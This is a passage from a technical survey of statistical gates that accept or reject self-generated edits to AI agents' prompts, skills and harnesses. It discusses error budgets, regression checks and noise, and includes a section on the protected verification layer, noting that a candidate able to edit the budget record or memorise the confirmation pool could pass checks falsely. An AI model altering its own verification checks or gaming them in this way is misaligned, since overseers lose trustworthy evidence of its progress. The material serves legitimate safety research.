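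ZayxShawn concedes that the theorem does not cover this dependence and relies on experiments to address it. The results are encouraging, but they do not test the gate very hard. PACE accepted at most about one edit per run, so the prompt never went through a long series of accepted edits that could adapt it to the 40 questions.

The audit could not distinguish a 2-point gain from no gain, because a score on 120 questions has a standard error of about 4 points at 70% accuracy. It also switched off random sampling, so it could have missed an edit that made the sampled answers more consistent.

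All the models were small and came from one family released in 2024, and a single proposer edited only their prompts. PACE needs only paired right-or-wrong results from a system, so it should also apply to edits of skills or code. ZayxShawn describes this generality as "argued, not shown".

### Unchanged agents with changing scores

Stronger models do not remove the noise. *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM 5.3 and MiniMax M2.5 on office work, coding and questions about a manufacturer's database. After each of three rounds, a method rewrites the agent's instructions or notes using records of the agent's attempts. The gate then runs the current and proposed versions once each on 20 validation tasks and accepts the proposal unless the score falls. This is looser than greedy acceptance, because a tie passes. One MiniMax agent adopted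 three new instructions in a row on ties, with both versions solving one, one and then two of the 20 tasks.

As a control, Li and colleagues ran agents that never change through the same procedure. On the office tasks, the unchanged GLM agent solved 60% of the validation tasks on one pass and 45% on the next. In the following round, its score fell from 55% (11 tasks) to 30% (six tasks). Both times, the gate would have rejected the agent as worse, even though it had not changed. The agents ran at a temperature of 0, which is meant to remove random variation, but the hosted models' outputs still varied.

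Across the three models, the second pass scored lower in ten of the 15 such office comparisons, the same in four and higher in one. Chance alone should produce about as many rises as falls, so something else, perhaps the order of the passes, may have lowered the second score. If so, the gate was biased against new versions as well as noisy.

Li and colleagues judge the accepted changes on 40 held-out tasks and correct for this noise. They score the unchanged agent four times and take the gap between its best and worst scores as the noise band. They then subtract the unchanged agent's gain from the revised agent's, and count the difference as an improvement only if it exceeds the band.

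The coding tasks gave the best results. With DeepSeek, each of the three revision methods had three runs, and seven of the nine comparisons exceeded the band. Two of eight did with GLM and one of seven with MiniMax, leaving out runs whose starting scores differed too much for a fair comparison. No method exceeded the band in every run on all three models.

Even the seven DeepSeek results depend on the correction. The unchanged DeepSeek agent happened to get worse in all three runs, by 7.5, 2.5 and 10 points, so subtracting its change made every gain look larger. Without the subtraction, only three of the nine gains exceed the band. The three methods also share one control score per run, so if the unchanged agent scores low by chance on its final pass, all three look better in that run.

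In one of the nine DeepSeek runs, the original agent solved 65% of the held-out coding tasks. It then accepted two new instructions. With the second, it solved 67.5% of the tasks on one pass and 42.5% on the next. A developer who had looked at only one of these passes could have concluded either that the revision slightly helped or that it did serious harm.

On the office tasks, only one result exceeded its band, a MiniMax run that did so by 2.5 points. No DeepSeek result exceeded its band, which was as wide as 17.5 points. On the database tasks, no run with a comparable starting score improved beyond the band. The accepted changes may still have helped, because a real gain of 10 points would often fall within bands this wide.

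On tests this small, PACE would probably have rejected all of the accepted office changes, both good and bad. With 20 tasks, even a candidate that does worse than the current version on none of them must do better on at least eight, a gain of 40 points. The largest validation gain among the accepted changes was 20 points.

### Requiring more than one improved task

*ScienceClaw* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler guard against lucky scores. Its agent solves research tasks in 23 disciplines, from chemistry to law. When the agent repairs a failed workflow, the system turns the repair into a written skill, reusable code, or both. The weights of the model that runs the tasks, Qwen3.5-27B, stay fixed throughout.

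The gate first resets the original task and checks that the agent can solve it again using the new parts. It then runs the agent on separate validation tasks. The candidate must raise the validation score (a clear gain in average quality can break a tie), stay within token and time limits, and meet every scientific constraint that the incumbent met.

Each discipline has only two validation episodes, each a batch of 16 items that the agent normally attempts once. A single lucky episode could therefore let a useless candidate through. The noise guard accepts a candidate only if at least two episodes improve and at most one gets worse.

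Zhang and colleagues calculate the effect with a simple model. Suppose a useless change affects two episodes, and each has a 10% chance of improving and a 10% chance of getting worse. Without the guard, the change passes if both improve or if one improves and the other stays the same:

0.1² + 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17

With the guard, both episodes must improve, so the chance falls to 0.1² = 0.01. The guard also rejects many helpful changes. If a change improves each episode with probability 0.5 and harms it with probability 0.1, the guard lowers its chance of passing from 0.65 to 0.25.

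These figures come from the model rather than from measured decisions, and they assume two affected episodes. A skill learned in one discipline can affect tasks in others. If a useless change affected ten episodes and the guard counted them together, then under the same model the guard would accept the change about 21% of the time, because two lucky episodes out of ten are not rare. Unlike PACE's threshold, the guard does not require more evidence as the number of chances grows.

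In the experiment, the gate accepted 70 of 161 candidates over seven rounds. Zhang and colleagues report an erroneous acceptance rate of 1.23%, compared with 3.80 to 7.25% for the competing systems. How much the guard contributed to this lower rate is unknown, because none of their 18 test configurations removes the guard alone. In tests that removed other parts of the gate, the system kept 59% of its improvement over an agent that never changed when the agent scored its own candidates instead of relying on the independent validation, and 55% when the gate ignored the check on the original task.

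The gate rejects any candidate that would lower the recorded validation score, so that score cannot fall from one accepted version to the next. Held-out tasks from other datasets, which the gate never used, give better evidence of progress. Success on those tasks rose from 77.7% to 91.3%, and Zhang and colleagues put the standard error of such a difference at no more than 1.84 points. That standard error accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation between runs of the whole process, and they say broader claims would need repeated runs.

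## One error budget for a whole run of changes (the Statistical Gödel Machine)

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) limits the chance of even one false acceptance in a run of any length, whereas PACE limits that chance for each edit. Wu, Yin and colleagues introduced it in *SGM* (2025, reworked in 2026) as a practical substitute for the Gödel machine's proofs. They count an acceptance as false if the candidate's true gain is zero or negative.

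Statisticians call the chance of at least one such error the familywise error rate. A limit on this rate is strict because a run with one false acceptance counts as a failure even if it also contains 50 real improvements. Wu and colleagues argue that this strictness is justified because an accepted edit becomes part of the incumbent and later edits build on it, so one harmful acceptance can lower performance for the rest of the run.

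### How the gate spends the budget

The error budget, δ, is the chance of a false acceptance that the developers will tolerate over the whole run, for instance 5%. Each candidate goes through up to six steps:

1. The proposer offers a candidate, and a cheap screening test on development data decides whether it goes any further.
2. The gate freezes the candidate and the incumbent, so that neither can change during the test.
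3. It reserves a share of the budget, α_k, where k counts the candidates that have got this far.
4. It collects fresh paired evidence by running both versions on newly drawn examples.
5. It accepts the candidate if the evidence passes a test that a useless candidate would pass with a probability of at most α_k. Otherwise the incumbent stays.
6. It records the evidence, the decision and the share it spent. A rejected candidate brings no refund.

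The gate has to reserve each candidate's share of the error budget before it receives the evidence. Otherwise it could assign a large share to whichever candidate got a lucky score.

The proof of the guarantee is short:

Pr(any false acceptance) ≤ Pr(false acceptance at test 1) + Pr(false acceptance at test 2) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ

The first step is to apply the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The events don't have to be independent, which matters here because each decision influences what the proposer tries next. But each test must keep its error probability within its own limit α_k, whatever happened before it.

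The shares must add up to no more than δ even if the run never ends. SGM can use the schedule α_k = δ/[k(k+1)]. With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the first K tests use δ × [1 − 1/(K+1)]. Ten tests use ten elevenths of the budget, and the total stays below δ however many tests follow. *EvoSteer* (2026), which describes another self-evolving system, applies the same sum twice, once over comparisons and once over repeated looks at each comparison.

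Any other list of shares with the same total would also work. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) gives the general form, which includes the equal shares of a Bonferroni correction. With equal shares, ten tests would get 0.005 each, eleven times what SGM's schedule gives the tenth test, but an eleventh test would get nothing.

Screening uses none of the error budget, so a proposer can discard any number of weak candidates before confirmation. In 2025, Wu and colleagues compared this arrangement with a schedule that shrinks the share every round, even when no test takes place. In an image-classification task, they added 4 points to the candidates' confirmation scores. The gate accepted this planted gain at its first confirmation, while the round-by-round schedule never did. However, the two schedules opened their confirmations in different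 rounds, and the revised paper no longer claims a general advantage.

### What the budget achieved in simulated runs

Wu and colleagues tested SGM on a program that estimates 36 integrals. The program's only setting is how finely it divides the interval, and this setting has seven possible values. An estimate succeeds if its error is at most 0.001. The true success rate for each value is easy to calculate, so they could tell exactly which acceptances were false. They made 2,000 runs under each rule.

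| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| Screening alone | 76.50% | 75.82% | about 320 |
| Separate 5% tests | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| SGM | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

SGM prevented every false acceptance, but it used about 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone and raised final success by less than 2 points. Separate 5% tests, with no error budget for the whole run, did just as well with fewer evaluations. When the permitted error was ten times smaller, screening alone also made no false acceptances, and it reached the same final success as SGM with less than a third of the evaluations.

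The budget made more difference in a second simulation, with 40 rounds per run, where candidates could bring a strong gain, a weak gain, no change or a loss. With separate 5% tests, 3.4 to 4.0% of runs contained a false acceptance, depending on the settings, compared with 0.15 to 0.20% under SGM. Almost all the false acceptances that SGM prevented were of useless changes rather than harmful ones. The separate tests let a harmful change through in at most one run out of 2,000.

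SGM also rejected more real improvements than separate tests did. Where the strong gains were large, its final performance was about 4% lower. Where they were smaller, it achieved only about a quarter of the improvement, because it accepted 0.32 beneficial changes per run instead of 1.30. The errors of separate tests would add up over thousands of rounds, but in runs of this length the guarantee's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

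### Later improvements are harder to accept

A smaller α_k requires stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues calculated how this affects a candidate with a gain of 0.10, which here means that it wins 55% of its comparisons with the incumbent and loses 45%. The table shows the chance that the gate accepts this real improvement within 512 comparisons, and the highest chance achievable by any test under the same limits.

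| Test | α | SGM's betting test | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 5% test | 0.05 | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| First in the run | 0.025 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Second | 0.0083 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Tenth | 0.00045 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Fortieth | 0.00003 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Part of the loss comes from the betting test, whose fixed stake suits larger gains. A better test could triple the chance of detecting the improvement at the tenth attempt, but it would still miss it more than 85% of the time.

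The other remedy is to collect more evidence. To detect this gain 80% of the time, an ordinary fixed-size test needs about 620 comparisons at the 5% level, 1,700 at the tenth share and 2,800 at the hundredth. This number grows slowly, so a system with plenty of test data could keep improving for a long time. But Wu and colleagues prove that if every test in this model has the same maximum size, the gate will accept only a finite number of changes, even in an endless run. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the acceptances would stop. Feng, Emerson and Simon had raised a related problem for updates to medical software.

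*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) concludes from the same trade-off that developers should report both their gate's error limit and how likely the gate is to accept improvements of stated sizes.

In an independent comparison, SGM rejected almost every update. Gao and colleagues tested two versions on reading questions and programming problems, with 30 runs of 30 rounds for each version. One version accepted no updates, and the other, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, accepted three across all its runs. Hoeffding's inequality relies only on the range of possible scores. With 200 questions, an update needs a measured gain of about 19 points to pass this test at a significance level of 0.025, and 28 points at the tenth share of the error budget.

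Gao and colleagues propose a gate that limits the expected share of bad updates among those it accepts, rather than the chance of accepting any bad update. Its threshold becomes easier to meet after each acceptance, because one mistake is a smaller share of ten accepted updates than of two. In the same comparison, an average of 2.78% of the updates it accepted were inferior. The average final gain was 24.8 points, compared with 23.6 for greedy acceptance and 22.4 for PACE.

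Those results are better than the method guarantees. The settings allowed an expected 30% of accepted updates to be bad, and an update counted as bad only if it lost at least 10 points. Three updates could each lose 9 points without any of them counting as bad. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to tolerance rules in general, since small approved losses can accumulate.

### One accepted change, one rejected change

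In 2026, Wu and colleagues also used SGM to manage a real training process for a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. After initial training, the proposer made three copies of the network in each round and trained them further at different learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment to the weights. One copy kept the current rate as a control. The copy that did best on the development images went to confirmation, where the gate compared it with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 other images.

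The gate accepted the first candidate, which was right where its parent was wrong on 3,941 draws and wrong where its parent was right on 954. The next candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images, so greedy acceptance would have kept it. The gate rejected it because, at confirmation, it was right where its parent was wrong on 401 draws and wrong where its parent was right on 405.

A separate audit on 12,804 images supported both decisions. Accuracy rose from 65.36% to 77.35% with the accepted change, and the rejected candidate would have added only 0.04 points. Some of the 12-point rise came from longer training, since the control copy improved by 3.4 points without a change in learning rate. The run shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but not that the budget was needed, because separate 5% tests would have led to the same two decisions.

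Wu and colleagues also stopped counting several results from the 2025 version as certified:

- On CIFAR-100, an image-classification benchmark, they had reported a certified gain of 5.51 points. The matched record of 30 pairs gives 1.54 points, because the earlier figure used a different baseline.
- On CIFAR-10, a simpler benchmark, they had reported an accepted gain of about 2 points. The lower bounds on that gain turned out to be negative, and one of them was −80 points. Such a bound has to allow for any change between −100 and +100 points, and 25 pairs of training runs are too few to narrow that range much.
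- On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the measured gain was positive but its lower bounds stayed below zero.
- An earlier 40-round ImageNet-100 run, on the same kind of photographs, had adopted two changes. They now treat it as exploratory, because the surviving records don't establish which test justified each change.

The changes may still have been useful. But the gate's last step matters because, without the paired results, the test and its share of the error budget, nobody can check afterwards whether an acceptance was justified.

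### What the system must not be able to change

The guarantee depends on a protected verification layer that no candidate may modify. This layer must include the objective, the evaluator, the supply of confirmation data, the test and the record of the budget. If a candidate could edit the record, it could give every later candidate the large first share of 2.5%. SGM therefore cannot let a candidate replace part of the gate, although the Gödel machine can.

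SGM certifies only that one frozen version beat another on a declared objective and a declared source of examples. As long as the objective and source stay the same, there is at least a 95% chance (for δ = 0.05) that every accepted version is better than the one before it, so that true performance never falls during the run.

The certificates don't carry over to a new objective. If developers switch from accuracy to speed after ten accepted changes, the ten certificates are no evidence that the latest version is faster than the original, and it may well be slower. Concept drift has a similar effect, because the certificates apply only to the old data.

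Resetting the error budget doesn't restore the original guarantee. With a 5% budget for each of ten periods, the chance of at least one false acceptance could be as high as 50%. Wu and colleagues say a change in the data requires a new argument about sampling as well as new accounting.

The ImageNet-100 certificates have a narrower limit, which is that they apply only to the pool of images both confirmations drew from. Reusing the pool is legitimate because the gate made new random draws after freezing the candidate, so the draws fairly estimate which version does better on the pool, however the proposer arrived at the candidate. But a system that had gradually memorised the pool would pass the same test. Its certificate would be correct for the pool but would not show how the system handles new photographs.

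### Correcting for the shift that an edit causes

SGM compares two versions on the same distribution of tasks, but in deployment an edit can change that distribution. For example, if an edit helps an assistant with long documents, its users may start to send it longer ones. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on SGM and tries to correct for this shift. Sengupta's gate covers edits to the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and step limits around a language model whose weights stay fixed.

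The gate runs both versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the candidate's gain that remains valid however often it looks. It then subtracts a penalty:

corrected bound = lower bound on the gain − ε × W₁

W₁ measures how far the candidate's scores have moved from the incumbent's, and ε is an assumed value for how strongly a change in the agent shifts the data it will encounter. If the lower bound is 4 points, W₁ is 10 points and ε is 0.5, the corrected bound is −1 point. The gate then accepts the edit only if the developers tolerate a 1-point loss.

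Under this correction, a large improvement brings a large penalty, because W₁ can never be smaller than the average gain. If ε is 1 or more, the corrected bound cannot be positive for any edit. The result therefore depends heavily on ε, and Sengupta acknowledges that no known method for estimating ε during a run comes with a guarantee. He also leaves open whether the whole arrangement is safe when the agent writes its own proposals.

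His budget schedule doesn't need a maximum number of tests. It divides δ by 3.39 × k × [log(k+1)]², which gives 0.031 for the first test and 0.00026 for the tenth when δ is 0.05. It is stricter than δ/[k(k+1)] from the second test until roughly the fiftieth, and looser after that. Such formulas need checking, because a similar one with 2 in place of 3.39 would exceed the budget by about 69%.

The experiments provide little evidence about the gate. Sengupta tested the agent on 52 software bugs but left the gate out of the full system because one round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for the other control methods combined. In a separate run, the gate accepted no edits, yet the agent solved 36 bugs, compared with 29 in a control run with the same configuration. The seven-bug difference must therefore be noise, and it is larger than the five-bug gain credited to the full system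 on the same model.

### Failing to find improvements and failing to certify them

If a gate accepts nothing for weeks, the proposer may have run out of good ideas, or the gate may lack the evidence to recognise them. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, offer a way to tell these apart. Their gate looks separately at tasks the current agent fails and tasks it already solves. They show that:

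overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

L is how much the failed tasks contribute to the overall gain, Z is the share of tasks the agent fails, and D is the average size of the change on tasks it solves. Suppose the agent fails 40% of its tasks, and a candidate raises the overall score by 8 points by doing better on them. If its results on the other 60% change by an average of 10 points in either direction, they lower the overall score by at most 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, so the candidate still gains at least 2 points.

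Like SGM, the method adds up the error chances of all the decisions in a run. It also guarantees a minimum size for each accepted gain, after allowing for estimation error. If the error chances add up to 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the total improvement is no smaller than the sum of those minimums.

The rule can reject real improvements when an agent is already good. With 90% success and an allowed change of 10 points on solved tasks, the gate must account for a possible loss of 9 points. Only 10 points of improvement remain, so an estimation error of 1 point is enough to block every candidate. Cai and colleagues therefore give a second rule that subtracts the candidate's measured losses instead of the largest allowed change. It can approve improvements above the first rule's ceiling, but it still needs more evaluations as the remaining gains shrink. In the worst case, halving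 the gap to a perfect score at least doubles the number of evaluations any reliable rule needs.

To find out why a run has stalled, Cai and colleagues re-evaluate all candidates, including the rejected ones, on tasks that neither the proposer nor the gate has used. They tested this on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, with three ways of generating changes and 96 outputs from each. The target was a contribution of at least 5 points from failed tasks and an average change of at most 50 points on solved ones. Between 26 and 39% of the outputs met this target in the re-evaluation, but the gate had approved only two of the 288.

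The agent appeared to be finding improvements that the gate couldn't certify. But the percentages are uncertain, because they rest on 56 tasks in each of four settings, and one of the 90% intervals runs from 13.5% to 64.6%. The target is also loose, because by the formula above, meeting it guarantees an overall gain only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks.

One rejected candidate gives firmer evidence. On the gate's 48 validation tasks, the candidate's estimated contribution from failed tasks was 14.6 points, but the lower bound was 3.8 and the rule required 5. In new runs on the re-evaluation tasks, its overall gain was at least 5.6 points. More validation tasks might have helped in this case, but a better proposer would not have helped.

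## Edits that raise the average and break what worked (SAGE)

The statistical gates described so far mostly test whether a candidate is better than the incumbent on average. An edit can pass such a test and still break something that worked. For example, the ImageNet-100 candidate that Wu and colleagues' gate accepted got 954 draws wrong that its parent got right.

Suppose a spreadsheet assistant solves 60 of 100 test tasks. An edit fixes 15 of the tasks it failed but breaks 10 that it used to solve, so its score rises to 65. If the ten broken tasks all involve merging tables, the assistant is now worse for people who used it for that, despite the higher score.

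*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent that edits itself after practising tasks. The edit raised completion from 41.6% to 45.2% on tasks the agent had never practised. After the edit, the agent completed 60% of those tasks more often and 29% less often. When the old and new versions ran the same task with the same random seed, 15.5% of the pairs went from failure to success and 11.9% went from success to failure, which is more than a quarter of the episodes the old version had completed. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since even a trivial edit can change the course of an episode.

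### The skill document and SkillOpt

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, describe the baseline that SAGE modifies. The agent's model stays fixed, and the system edits a skill document that the agent receives with each task. The finished documents are short, between 379 and 1,995 tokens (roughly 300 to 1,500 words). A second model, the optimizer, writes the edits:

1. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks, normally 40, with the current document.
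2. The optimizer reads the failures and successes in small groups and proposes additions, deletions and replacements.
3. It ranks the proposals and applies at most four of them, which produces the candidate document.
4. The agent runs the candidate on a separate selection set, and the gate accepts it only if its average score is strictly higher than the incumbent's.
5. If the gate rejects the candidate, the optimizer receives a record of the failed edits so that it can avoid repeating them.

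*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which compares five methods of this kind, runs the old and new documents on the same validation cases but decides whether to keep the edit by comparing their average scores. The results show which tasks the edit broke, but the gate doesn't use that information. SkillOpt's optimizer gets some of it from the second pass through the training tasks onwards, when it compares results on 20 tasks under the old and new documents, lists the regressions, and writes guidance to prevent them.

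With GPT-5.5, SkillOpt raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.8% to 82.3%, with one to four accepted updates on each. On LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions about advanced mathematics, a single accepted update raised the score from 37.6% to 66.9%. The scores are from separate test questions, so the gains are not just luck on the selection set. Yang and colleagues tested the system without several of its other parts but never without the gate, so it is unclear how much the gate contributed.

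### How SAGE decides

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, keep SkillOpt's optimizer and replace its gate. The new gate compares the two documents task by task. It counts the wins, w, which are tasks that only the candidate solves, and the regressions, ℓ, which are tasks that only the incumbent solves. It accepts the candidate if three conditions hold:

- **Weighted gain:** w − λℓ > 0, where λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins it takes to make up for one regression.
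- **Reliability:** a one-sided binomial test gives a p-value below α. The test calculates how often a candidate that only breaks even would get at least w wins out of w + ℓ disagreements.
- **Cap:** ℓ divided by the number of tasks the incumbent solved is at most τ.

Under the second condition, the share of disagreements a candidate must win to break even depends on λ. If it wins a share q, its average weighted gain per disagreement is q − λ(1 − q), which is zero when q = λ/(1 + λ). The break-even share is therefore half when λ = 1 and two-thirds when λ = 2.

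For example, a candidate with nine wins and one regression passes the test at α = 0.05 when λ = 1, because a break-even candidate would do at least this well with probability 11/1,024, or about 0.011. When λ = 2, SAGE rejects the same candidate, even though its weighted gain is still positive, at 9 − 2 = 7. A break-even candidate now wins two-thirds of its disagreements and would do at least this well about 10% of the time.

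| Regressions | Wins needed, λ = 1 | Wins needed, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 18 |

The cap differs because no number of newly solved tasks can make up for exceeding it. If the incumbent solves 40 tasks and τ is 5%, SAGE rejects any candidate that fails three of them, even if it solves 30 tasks that the incumbent couldn't.

Setting λ, α and τ all to 1 reproduces SkillOpt's rule. At any stricter setting, SAGE accepts only candidates that SkillOpt's gate would also accept from the same incumbent. Runs of the two methods soon diverge, though, because once SAGE rejects an edit that SkillOpt accepts, their optimizers work on different documents.

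The test allows for noise in one comparison, as ZayxShawn's PACE does, but it has no error budget for the whole run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also acknowledge that the method repeatedly tests the optimizer's edits on the same validation tasks. The method needs tasks with a right-or-wrong result, so it cannot detect when a candidate still passes a task but does it less well.

### Results on five benchmarks

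Wang and colleagues compared the two gates on five benchmarks with four models: DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6. Both gates received the same number of proposed edits and used the same number of tokens. The regression rate is the share of tasks solved with the current document that fail after an accepted edit.

SAGE had a lower regression rate in 19 of the 20 settings and tied in the other, GLM-5.2 on SearchQA. It had a higher final score in all 20, by 8.73 points on average. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4. "Paired only" is SAGE without the binomial test.

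| Benchmark | Regressions, SkillOpt | Regressions, SAGE | Score, SkillOpt | Score, paired only | Score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 36.5% | 0% | 34.15 | 46.58 | 48.78 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 16.6% | 0% | 47.56 | 50.97 | 51.22 |
| SearchQA | 4.8% | 3.7% | 81.71 | 82.44 | 84.15 |
| OfficeQA | 42.8% | 0% | 32.93 | 40.48 | 45.12 |
| ALFWorld | 2.5% | 1.9% | 66.58 | 69.92 | 72.92 |

The only ablation is the paired-only version. Across all 20 settings, it accounts for 6.20 points of the gain, and the binomial test adds the other 2.53. With λ and τ at 1, the paired-only rule would be identical to SkillOpt's, so its gain presumably comes from the extra weight on regressions, the cap, or both. Wang and colleagues do not separate the two or report the values of λ, α and τ they used.

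The test sets were probably small. DeepSeek-V4's SkillOpt and SAGE scores on the first four benchmarks in the table are all multiples of 1/82, which suggests that each benchmark had 82 tasks. If so, SAGE solved 12 more tasks on LiveMath and 10 more on OfficeQA, but only three more on SpreadsheetBench and two more on SearchQA. The paired-only scores aren't multiples of 1/82, so they may come from a different number of tasks or runs. Even if the test sets were small, gains in all 20 settings are hard to explain by chance.

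The edits may not have caused all of the regressions. A model that gets a hard question right only some of the time can fail it on a second attempt with the same document, and the regression rate would include that failure. The rates are highest on LiveMath and OfficeQA, where all four models score lowest under SkillOpt. Wang and colleagues conclude that harmful edits are more likely on these benchmarks, but inconsistent answers would produce the same pattern. Running the unchanged document twice, as Li and colleagues did with their agents, would help distinguish harmful edits from inconsistent answers.

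### A gate that accepts nothing breaks nothing

SAGE's regression rate is 0% in 13 of the 20 settings, including every model on LiveMath, SpreadsheetBench and OfficeQA. A gate that rejected every edit would also have a rate of 0%. Wang and colleagues don't report how many edits SAGE accepted or how the starting documents scored, so we can't tell from the regression rates alone whether SAGE accepted any edits in those 13 settings.

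SAGE could realistically reject a good update when the validation set is small. In Yang and colleagues' work, LiveMath had 35 training questions, and their default split implies about 18 for selection. The update that raised GPT-5.5's test score by 29 points would be expected to gain about five of those 18. With five gains, it would pass SAGE's test at λ = 1 only if it broke nothing, and it would fail at λ = 2 regardless.

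Yang and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3.6, so their results allow a rough check of SAGE on that model. On LiveMath, their Qwen3.6 scored about 30% with either no skill document or a hand-written one, and 41.6% with SkillOpt. Wang and colleagues' Qwen3.6 scored 40.3% with SkillOpt and 57.1% with SAGE. If the two set-ups are comparable, SAGE must have accepted at least one useful edit, because an unedited document would have scored far below 57%.

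On OfficeQA, the same check suggests the opposite. Yang and colleagues' model scored 45.9% with no document. Wang and colleagues' model scored 37.1% with SkillOpt and 47.4% with SAGE. The score with SAGE is about what the model might have scored if SAGE had rejected every edit. Rejecting them all would still have been the right decision, since the edits that SkillOpt accepted would have made the agent worse. But SAGE would then have prevented damage on OfficeQA without improving the agent.

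### Replaying protected cases

SAGE needs a validation set with many tasks. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agents that revise themselves while they work, when the only evidence is a few recorded sessions. After a failure, the agent writes itself a rule, such as checking a file path before deleting anything. The rule applies provisionally until the gate accepts or rejects it.

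The gate tests the new rule by replaying up to three sessions with the failure and up to two protected cases. A protected case is a recorded session and the measures it scored well on, such as task completion or correct use of tools. The rule must improve the faulty measure by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one failed session. The gate rejects the rule if any measure falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session, however much the rule helped elsewhere, which is like setting λ to infinity in SAGE.

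Tayebati and colleagues ran the system 16 times, with four models on three families of benchmarks. Replay approved 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 did not fix the fault that prompted them. The other 211 (55%) fixed it but harmed protected behaviour, in one case lowering task completion by 0.60. A gate that checked only the original fault would have kept all 211. About a third of the rules that fixed their fault therefore did visible damage elsewhere.

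The true share could be higher, because two protected cases are a very small sample and the gate doesn't select the ones most relevant to the rule. The system also records a session for replay only after a confirmed failure in it, so a session that went well throughout is never protected.

The true share could also be lower. Replaying five sessions with four measures each produces 20 scores, any of which could drop by chance even if the rule is harmless. If each score had an independent 3% chance of dropping, the gate would reject a harmless rule about 46% of the time. Tayebati and colleagues concede that noise in the scoring may explain some of the drops, and they did not repeat the replays to check whether the verdicts changed.

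On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the gate could not use replay because each replay would have meant rebuilding the task's environment. Instead, it checked the next three sessions and kept a rule if the fault became less common. With no earlier history to compare against, it counted the fault as having previously occurred in every session, so a rule passed if the fault was absent from even one of the three. This trial included no protected cases. The gate kept all 70 rules that the agents proposed on Terminal-Bench.

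Average task-completion scores were higher with the system than without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. In the larger of these two experiments, the system raised the score from 0.701 to 0.723 on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. These comparisons do not show what the gate itself contributed, because Tayebati and colleagues did not test a version that kept every rule immediately. The whole system cost 1.72 times as much to run as the plain agent.

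### Wrong diagnoses and accumulated rules

Many of the 211 rejected rules resemble the start of what Chu and colleagues call a misattribution cascade, in which a wrong diagnosis leads to a fix that often does damage. During development, Tayebati and colleagues found that the language models scoring the agents were counting harmless tool calls as faults, when the agent had only read its own notes and rules. This error appeared in 14% of the explanations the researchers sampled and produced 31 undeserved scores of zero. After they added guidance to the scorers' instructions, it appeared in 0.17% of explanations and produced one undeserved zero. Without that correction, an agent could have written rules to avoid harmless calls.

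*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) tries to limit wrong diagnoses by separating the description of a failure from its explanation. A critic model receives the record of the agent's actions but not the agent's prompt or code. It labels symptoms, such as a missing step or an invalid tool argument, and a later stage decides what to change. When Zhang gave the critic the prompt and code as well, regressions on the development tasks rose from 18 to 40. Success on those tasks rose from 78.5% to 83.5%, while success on held-out tasks fell from 34.2% to 32.5%. This suggests that the added access led to fixes that overfit the development tasks, though the held-out difference is small.

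Rules that are harmless alone can also do harm together. In Tayebati and colleagues' AppWorld run with GPT-5.6 Luna, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the run to 70 in the last. Over the same period, the agent using these rules went from leading the plain agent by 0.017 to trailing it by 0.016. The gate had approved each rule, but the rules may have contradicted one another, or there may have been too many for the agent to use well. Only five runs had data of this kind, and chance alone would produce a trend this clear, in either direction, in at least one of them about 10% of the time.

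A second check replays all the recorded cases with all the active rules. It would probably have missed this decline, because it only detects drops of at least 0.05 on a recorded case, and the decline was made up of smaller losses spread over tasks that were mostly not recorded.

### When a valid revision has to break something

A strict gate can reject useful changes along with harmful ones. In one of Zhang's runs, a candidate fixed 42 development tasks and broke 28. SkillOpt's gate would have accepted it. At λ = 1 SAGE would have narrowly rejected it, with a p-value of about 0.06, and at λ = 2 its weighted gain would have been 42 − 56 = −14. Zhang's gate rejected it, which prevented the 28 regressions but also discarded the 42 fixes.

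Zhang also measured what this strictness costs over a whole run on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites:

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out success | 34.2% | 35.0% |
| Fixes on development tasks | 214 | 230 |
| Regressions on development tasks | 18 | 95 |
| Releases with too many regressions | 0 | 4 |

The gate prevented most of the regressions. Held-out success was 0.8 points lower with it, a difference small enough to be noise. But with or without the gate, the system solved about 80% of the development tasks and only about 35% of the held-out ones. Zhang's gate tests candidates on the same tasks the proposer learns from, so counting regressions on those tasks does little to prevent overfitting.

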